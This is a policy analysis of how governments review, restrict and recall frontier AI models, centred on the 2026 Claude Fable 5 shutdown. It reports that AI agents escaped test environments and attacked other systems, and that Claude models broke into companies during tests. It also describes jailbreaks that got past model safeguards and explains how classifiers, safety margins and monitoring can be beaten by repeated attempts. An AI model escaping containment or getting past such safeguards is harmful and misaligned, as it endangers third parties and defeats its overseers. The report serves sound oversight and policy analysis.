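OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, 2026. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available quickly. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. OpenAI launched the model the next day.

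The delay lasted 13 days, less than half of what the order allows, and probably did OpenAI little harm. But the government hadn't finished its framework in June, so the company had no completed set of rules to satisfy. No public document shows whether officials used the time to find and fix serious flaws in their own systems or to decide what they wanted.

Google has since given the government early access to two of its models. Meta had not joined the voluntary programme by late June, when the White House publicly pressed it to sign (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Six weeks later, Meta attended a White House meeting about the framework.

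### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argues that it is. In its account, the government now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets the model early and approves the date of public release. The government's treatment of Anthropic showed other developers the consequences of refusing, and OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks later. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation on the day of that launch, reached much the same conclusion.

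Tillipman adds that the government can make the review compulsory through its own purchases. An agency buying an AI system could accept bids only from companies that take part, or it could score their bids higher. Scoring also puts pressure on companies, because one that keeps losing contracts by a few points will soon join. The requirement can even reach a developer that sells nothing to the government, since a contractor that uses the developer's model in a product for the Pentagon can pass the requirement on to the developer.

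Government guidance has become law before. FedRAMP, a programme that checks the security of cloud services, started as guidance to federal agencies and became a practical requirement for selling to them. Congress later wrote it into law.

The administration's case starts with the danger from models that, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026), can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex attacks with little human help. If officials get such a model a month early, they can repair government systems before an attacker has it. The NSA also has classified information about real attackers that no company's testers can match. In the administration's view, a voluntary scheme provides these benefits without heavy regulation that would slow American companies.

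The largest developers didn't object publicly. Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it "an important step". Tillipman thinks they had practical reasons, since they want government contracts and would help write the terms.

The order is formally voluntary, but a large developer would be reckless to treat it that way after June. Even calling it "licensing" slightly overstates the protections it gives companies. Someone who applies for an ordinary licence can usually read the standard, expect an answer by some date and appeal against a refusal. This order uses a classified test and creates no right that a company could enforce in court. The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but objects mainly to a president doing such things alone and in secret.

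### California and New York

California's *SB 53* took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Every covered developer must publish a report on each new frontier model before or when releasing it.

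The law is modest, but a company that violates its own published framework now breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex would be a natural first case, since the dispute is about whether OpenAI followed its own framework. No fine under the law has become public.

SB 53 can't stop a release, and a developer could comply by publishing a framework with weak thresholds and following it. But the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer couldn't legally claim that its flaw-finding model was harmless if its own tests showed otherwise.

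Its definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Claude models broke into companies during tests in 2026, but the break-ins probably didn't count under this rule because nobody was hurt. They would still count if a model had deceived its developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

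New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which the legislature enacted in 2026. The changes removed the prohibition, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and made most of the text consistent with California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has yet enforced it.

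CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest proposals have failed and moderate ones have passed. Legislators seem willing to require companies to explain their decisions, but not to dictate what those decisions should be.

A $1 million fine is small for the companies these laws cover. It equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that just meets the $500 million threshold, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. If launching the flaw-finder a month early would earn $100 million, a single fine wouldn't change the developer's decision to launch. Bad publicity, or a hospital's lawsuit citing the violation, might matter more.

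### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than the state laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. CSIS notes that the risks covered by the Act include large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights, while American bills concentrate on mass casualties and billion-dollar damage.

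These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web explained that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

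| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | Over 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue | About the same as California's | Over 10^25 training operations |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | Not by advance approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
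| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

A developer in Europe doesn't need the Commission's approval before launching a model. If the Commission later found that the flaw-finder posed a serious risk, it could require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. That would work well for a hosted service, but not for weights the developer had already published.

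The first major cases may come soon. On December 4, 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after the companies' agents escaped test environments and attacked other systems. By mid-October it had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argued that the law exempts research, which would put such tests outside the Commission's authority.

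The exemption covers research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. It is most helpful to companies when the model, like Anthropic's internal research model, was never a product. But it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that it never meant to test in the real world, because the test environment was supposed to be sealed. The Commission could reply that a company shouldn't gain an exemption by failing to seal the environment.

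The Commission also points out that the law requires providers of the riskiest models to deal with risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. That duty would mean little if every accident during development counted as exempt research. No court has decided the matter, but the Commission's position looks stronger for models already on sale in Europe than for those that never left the laboratory.

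### Two proposals for a federal law

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. On October 16 Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Both would let the government block a model if there is an imminent risk that it will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. They differ on who checks the model, who decides whether to block it and how much proof is required.

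| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Evaluators that the Commerce Department licenses | Evaluators that register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Who decides | The secretary of commerce, subject to a hearing and court review | A federal court, if Commerce asks it to |
| On what proof | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary one is enough for the first 45 days | A detailed case that the court judges without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators |
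| Who can tighten the standards | Commerce, through new rules | Only Congress |
| State laws on frontier AI safety | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a first order to stop a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding, and would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime. These orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, so officials could not use those grounds to repeat the export order against Fable 5.

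Anthropic's draft bill would have a court decide before a model is blocked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. This omission is the reverse of the one that critics see in the precautionary principle, which they say ignores the harm done by restrictions.

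The order of steps matters most for published weights. Suppose Commerce learns on Monday that a developer will publish the flaw-finder's weights on Wednesday. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could stop the release on Tuesday and defend the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have to persuade a judge by Wednesday. Judges can act fast in an emergency, but a detailed case about what a new model can do takes time to prepare, and a ruling on Thursday would come too late to stop the release.

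Anthropic's approach is easier to defend for a hosted model, because the developer can still withdraw the model after a hearing and a judge can protect a company from an official who wants to punish it. Anthropic has good reason to worry about such officials, having fought the Defense Department in court since early 2026. A better bill might let the secretary act first only when a release would be irreversible, and otherwise require a court order.

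The evaluators would also differ between the two versions, but in both the developer hires its own evaluator, which must report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the draft forbids payments that depend on the result. But an evaluator may still go easy on a company because it wants to be hired again the next year.

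The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would require the Commerce Department to revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This gives evaluators a strong reason to record the problems they find. The rule would apply only to evaluators of developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which is probably a handful of companies.

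Under the FRONTIER Act, protection is adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. This resembles the option-value calculations for a single release, and evaluators would have the same trouble finding the figures. The bill also addresses marginal risk by excluding harm from information that people can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore couldn't excuse dangerous answers by showing that a rival's chatbot gives them too.

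Both proposals have a serious gap because the damage threshold applies only to a single incident or an imminent disaster. If 10,000 criminals each used the flaw-finder to steal $1 million, the losses would reach $10 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. An emergency order is unsuited to harm that builds up gradually, so ordinary safeguards and incident reports would have to deal with it. The FRONTIER Act improves on California's law here by counting any loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt.

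Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research, but he considers it much weaker overall. He thinks it may make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under current law. The draft is also less ambitious than Anthropic's public position might suggest. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for "surgical" limits on state laws, but the company admitted after the leak that the draft's wording on those limits was "not precise enough" and promised lawmakers a revision.

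Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Anthropic's text was a discussion draft that still needed its promised rewrite.

### When a model might count as speech

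The First Amendment makes American courts suspicious of any rule that requires permission before publication, known as a prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required three protections when officials review speech in advance: the delay before a court reviews the decision must be short, the court must rule promptly, and the censor, rather than the speaker, must go to court and prove the case.

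It isn't clear that these rules apply to AI models. Courts gave source code some protection in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, but people write and read source code, while nobody reads a model's trillion weights. A court could treat the weights as part of a machine and a hosted model as a service, which governments routinely regulate. But a model's main product is language, and its users have their own right to speak and to receive information. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who considers these the most important current legal questions in AI and wants advocates to find good test cases.

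If courts apply *Freedman*, the secret federal review would be hard to defend because it has no public standard and guarantees no hearing. The government would answer that companies agreed to it. The FRONTIER Act would be easier to defend because it sets time limits and puts the burden of proof on the secretary. But a developer could be delayed 45 days before a final decision and would have to start the challenge itself. Anthropic's draft fits *Freedman* best, since the government would have to go to a judge first. Safety advocates dislike that requirement most, but it may help a law survive in court.

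The government may find it hardest to stop the releases that matter most, because posting weights for anyone to download looks more like publishing than selling access to a hosted model does, which looks like commerce. Courts can allow a prior restraint in an extreme case, as a judge did for six months in 1979 over the hydrogen bomb article. A test showing the flaw-finder breaking into current hospital systems would be much better evidence for such an order than a general fear of AI.

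An administration that acts alone also faces a legal problem, because American courts expect Congress to clearly authorise major new kinds of regulation. An overt licensing system based only on an executive order would probably fail for that reason, which may be why the order invokes no licensing power. A voluntary arrangement is difficult to challenge, because a company has to show that the government forced it to take part, and a company that wants its next model cleared has little reason to sue.

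### Secrecy, staff and favours

Some secrecy is sensible because, if the NSA published its hacking test, developers could train their models to do badly on it and attackers would learn what the agency worries about. Tillipman accepts this but distinguishes the test questions from the standard. The government could keep the questions classified and still publish the kind of ability that makes a model covered, along with a way to contest the decision.

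The NSA both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch the agency's errors. It suggests using research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have cleared staff and don't depend on AI companies for money. This would lengthen the review, but a mistake about a model that can break into hospitals would do more harm than the delay.

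Before the order, the government had a more open reviewer, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had completed more than 40 assessments under publicly announced agreements. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre to stop publishing results while the administration carried out the order. She would give the centre the leading role again, with the NSA supplying classified information, but says it lacks the money and legal backing for the job.

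The workload could easily exceed what a small office can handle. Suppose six developers each finish a covered model every two months, and every review takes the full 30 days. The government would have 36 reviews a year, with about three under way at any time. Each review would need staff who can test a model that is better at hacking than most of them, and the companies under review pay such people far more than a government does. The FRONTIER Act would also add the job of licensing evaluators and require three sets of regulations within 180 days.

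Favouritism is a risk because early access is valuable and the order has no criteria for who gets it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names its own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party's. The administration could also delay one company's model while clearing a rival's, including a rival in which the president's family has invested. These cases are hypothetical, but outsiders could not easily detect them under the present rules.

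Officials can also favour companies without being corrupt, because they talk to the ones they know. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent when the White House previewed its framework. A start-up that builds a strong hacking model may have to guess whether the review covers it, while OpenAI can ask someone who attended the preview. Just Security reports that one law firm was already advising clients to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners.

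The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the government publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A network of rural hospitals could then qualify because it runs critical systems and can keep a model secure, even if it has no contacts in Washington. Publishing the list of partners would also help, though some partners might reasonably object that this would make them targets.

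### Models that nobody releases

Most of these rules start to apply when a company prepares to share a model with outsiders. Under the executive order, the government gets access before a developer releases a model to trusted partners, so there is no deadline for that access if the developer lets only its own staff use its flaw-finding model. The developer could still ask the NSA for an assessment, but it would have little reason to.

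EU law mostly covers models on the market, but an explanatory passage treats some internal use the same way. A company's use is exempt only if it is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a company's chatbot might fail the second condition, and an agent that breaks into a health database might fail the third. Explanatory passages guide judges but do not bind them, so whether the law covers such uses may be another question for the planned investigations.

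California's emergency services office receives the summaries of internal risks but can't order a company to stop. The FRONTIER Act goes furthest, because it would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release. The largest developers would also have an evaluator who could see their unredacted records at any time and might notice the danger.

A company with no revenue could still avoid most of these requirements. Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion from investors and trains a powerful model but sells nothing. It would fall below the revenue thresholds of $500 million in California and $50 million in the FRONTIER Act, however dangerous its model was. Commerce could issue an emergency order against it, but the laboratory would not need a safety framework, an annual audit or a licensed evaluator. It would have to report its own critical incidents.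 Apart from those reports, Commerce would probably depend on an employee to speak up. SB 53 bars frontier developers of any size from punishing covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk.

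## Withdrawing a model after release: Claude Fable 5

The US government has already made a developer withdraw a frontier model, and it did so without an AI-specific law. On June 12, 2026, ten days after Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Users everywhere lost access to both models that night, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The case is the best evidence so far on whether a government can recall a hosted model.

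### How Fable's safeguards work

Fable 5 differs from the restricted Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. Anthropic assumed that any single safeguard would sometimes fail, so it used several, an approach known as defence in depth. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and analysed past conversations for signs of misuse. It also added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation. At launch on June 9, the classifiers redirected suspected hacking, most biology and chemistry questions, and apparent distillation attempts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

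In July Anthropic published the four categories that its hacking classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models miss | Block, until Anthropic can limit this work to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
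| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The third row contains most of what Anthropic calls its safety margin, the requests it blocks although they are probably harmless. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and blocks everything above 50 without a margin or everything above 20 with one. A trick that lowers the score by 35 points would bring a request rated 80 down to 45, which gets through without the margin but is blocked with it. The same trick would get a request rated 40 through even with the margin, but that request was probably harmless. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model, and expected users to find it frustrating.

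Some attacks are visible only across many conversations, so Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days. It promises not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases. Many business customers would prefer that Anthropic keep no copy. In September, Anthropic introduced a system for them that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026).

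One layer of monitoring, in use since June, has Claude assess each conversation right after it answers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Fable 5 this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the method would raise about 13 false alarms for every harmful conversation it caught, so Claude also rates how urgently a person should look at each case.

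Anthropic never claimed that these safeguards were unbreakable. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a wide range of harmful tasks, without finding one. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. According to CNAS (2026), a security think tank, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. In April the institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours.

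### Three days from launch to shutdown

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, about a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify flaws in software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and had heard no objection.

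| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches both models |
| June 11, evening | Amazon calls administration officials |
| June 12, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to an Anthropic source |
| June 12, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| June 12, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
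| June 26 | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

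An order meant to keep the models from foreigners therefore cut off Americans too, and the foreigners it cut off included allies. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Several European politicians concluded that their countries needed AI that no foreign government could switch off.

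### What the two sides said

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's position. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and the hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. He found the refusal odd from a company that presents itself as careful and had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

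Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. According to the statement, the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and the letter contained no specific details about the security concern. The flaws Anthropic had seen in a demonstration were, by its account, minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled a model whenever someone found a narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release a new model.

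Officials and Anthropic agreed that the underlying model was dangerous. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. They disagreed about what a small failure of the safeguards meant. Officials had learned within three days of the launch that outsiders could get past the filters, and they couldn't know how much further the next attempt would go. Anthropic judged the failure by its marginal risk, meaning how much it added to the tools attackers already had.

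The evidence on the finding itself favours Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. It adds that the Commerce Department's own testing centre had examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to rescind the order because it took good tools away from defenders.

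Some of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which ran the comparison with other models, and from Moussouris, whom it asked to read the report. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws. On June 30 it added that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic itself classes writing exploits as high-risk work that the classifiers should block. Every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, so Fable 5's code probably helped attackers very little. But the existence of that code makes the officials' alarm easier to understand.

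Anthropic's warning that all releases would stop was too broad in June. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not reach the level Mythos had set, so the government had no plans to treat them the same way. This would explain why GPT-5.5 stayed online even though British testers had found a universal jailbreak for it. The warning is more accurate now, because other developers have models with comparable hacking abilities and nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks.

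Two other possible reasons for the order remain unproven. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the jailbreak, but it couldn't establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. Critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over how the military could use its models. Sacks denied any connection. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes people who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

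### An export law without an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific buyers. No earlier letter had been nearly as broad. The government did not publish the letter or its reasons, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on June 16.

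Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. The department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreign nationals from all countries. It also had to treat the use of a hosted model as an export, although users receive only the model's answers and not its weights. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but cloud computing has traditionally been treated as a service.

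Commerce could reply that a foreign company might gain much of the technology without the weights by training its own model on the answers (distillation). That worry is reasonable, but under the department's own guidance, merely potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic, calling the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might be covered. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter restricted the models themselves without mentioning particular answers. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it.

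No court has settled the question. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a company that used the models, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government could therefore send another developer the same kind of letter, and that developer would have to comply before contesting it.

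### What Anthropic agreed to

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models, though Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about the rest of its Mythos 5 partners.

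Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem without making the model worse for defenders. She was partly right, because the new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

A 99% block rate gives less protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic responds that the rare successes may contain some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Monitoring can also detect the pattern that 100 suspicious requests leave in the stored data.

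The false alarms have since become less of a problem. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards just as strong. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks did not improve safety.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and it set up a programme for researchers to report them. These promises address the weakest part of the June episode, when the government learned of a problem from Amazon by phone. But Anthropic made nearly all of the published commitments. The government didn't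 announce what evidence it would need before another recall or how quickly it would review a fix.

### A scale for how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no shared way to judge whether a jailbreak was serious. Anthropic has since proposed one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four questions.

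| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do this with other tools | Even experts work much faster |
| Breadth | It works on one flaw only | It works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works almost immediately |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is public |

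The total gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Scorers can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0, however easy it is to use.

This rule makes the first criterion decisive. According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, weaker models could do everything Fable 5 had done, so the capability gain was zero and the finding was level 0. An official who thought the report revealed a deeper weakness would have disputed that score, but the dispute would have been about a specific claim that a third party could test by giving other models the same task.

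The scale also has a moving baseline, the same problem that makes marginal risk hard to use. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then would have been serious, but it would be level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Lowering the rating makes sense when people have had years to fix a flaw, but less sense when the baseline has moved only because a rival released a poorly safeguarded model last week and hospitals are still running the vulnerable software.

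Anthropic presented the scale in July as an early draft, and neither the government nor another developer appears to have announced since then that it would use it. Until someone other than the developer scores the models, the scale mainly helps Anthropic explain its own decisions.

### Recall as an enforcement tool

The June order shows that a government can get a hosted model withdrawn quickly. Users lost Fable 5 less than five hours after the letter arrived, and about a day after Amazon's call. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, which software usually lacks. But a hosted model has one, because every request goes through computers that the developer controls or rents.

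The recall's protective benefit is less clear. The abilities described in Amazon's report remained available through Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 throughout. The order removed only the abilities that a worse jailbreak might have revealed later, and nobody has published evidence that such a jailbreak was in use. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the vetted defenders in Project Glasswing, who already had permission to use the model's hacking abilities and so gained nothing new from a way around Fable's filters.

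A mistaken recall still does much less harm than a permanent ban. If a model's benefits were spread evenly over a year, a 19-day outage would lose about 5% of them. That loss would be reasonable if officials had good grounds to fear a disaster, though the figure leaves out the harm to a hospital that depended on the model. Customers may also avoid a service that the government can switch off without notice.

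A narrower order could have done less harm. The government might have required Anthropic to send more hacking-related requests to Opus 4.8 until it had a fix, or to limit Fable 5 temporarily to customers it had already verified. Either measure would have inconvenienced many people, but fewer than the shutdown did. Export law is badly suited to such distinctions because it controls who receives a technology, while the danger in this case depended on what people asked the model to do.

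Recalling a model on secret evidence can also make later problems harder to find. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Developers also have a reason to report jailbreaks of rivals' models if one report can take a model offline for weeks. A published severity standard and a quick independent test would make that tactic less effective, and would let developers disclose minor jailbreaks without risking a recall.

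The recall was possible only because Anthropic had never published the weights. If it had posted them on June 9, people would have had three days to copy the model before the letter arrived, and Anthropic could not have switched those copies off.
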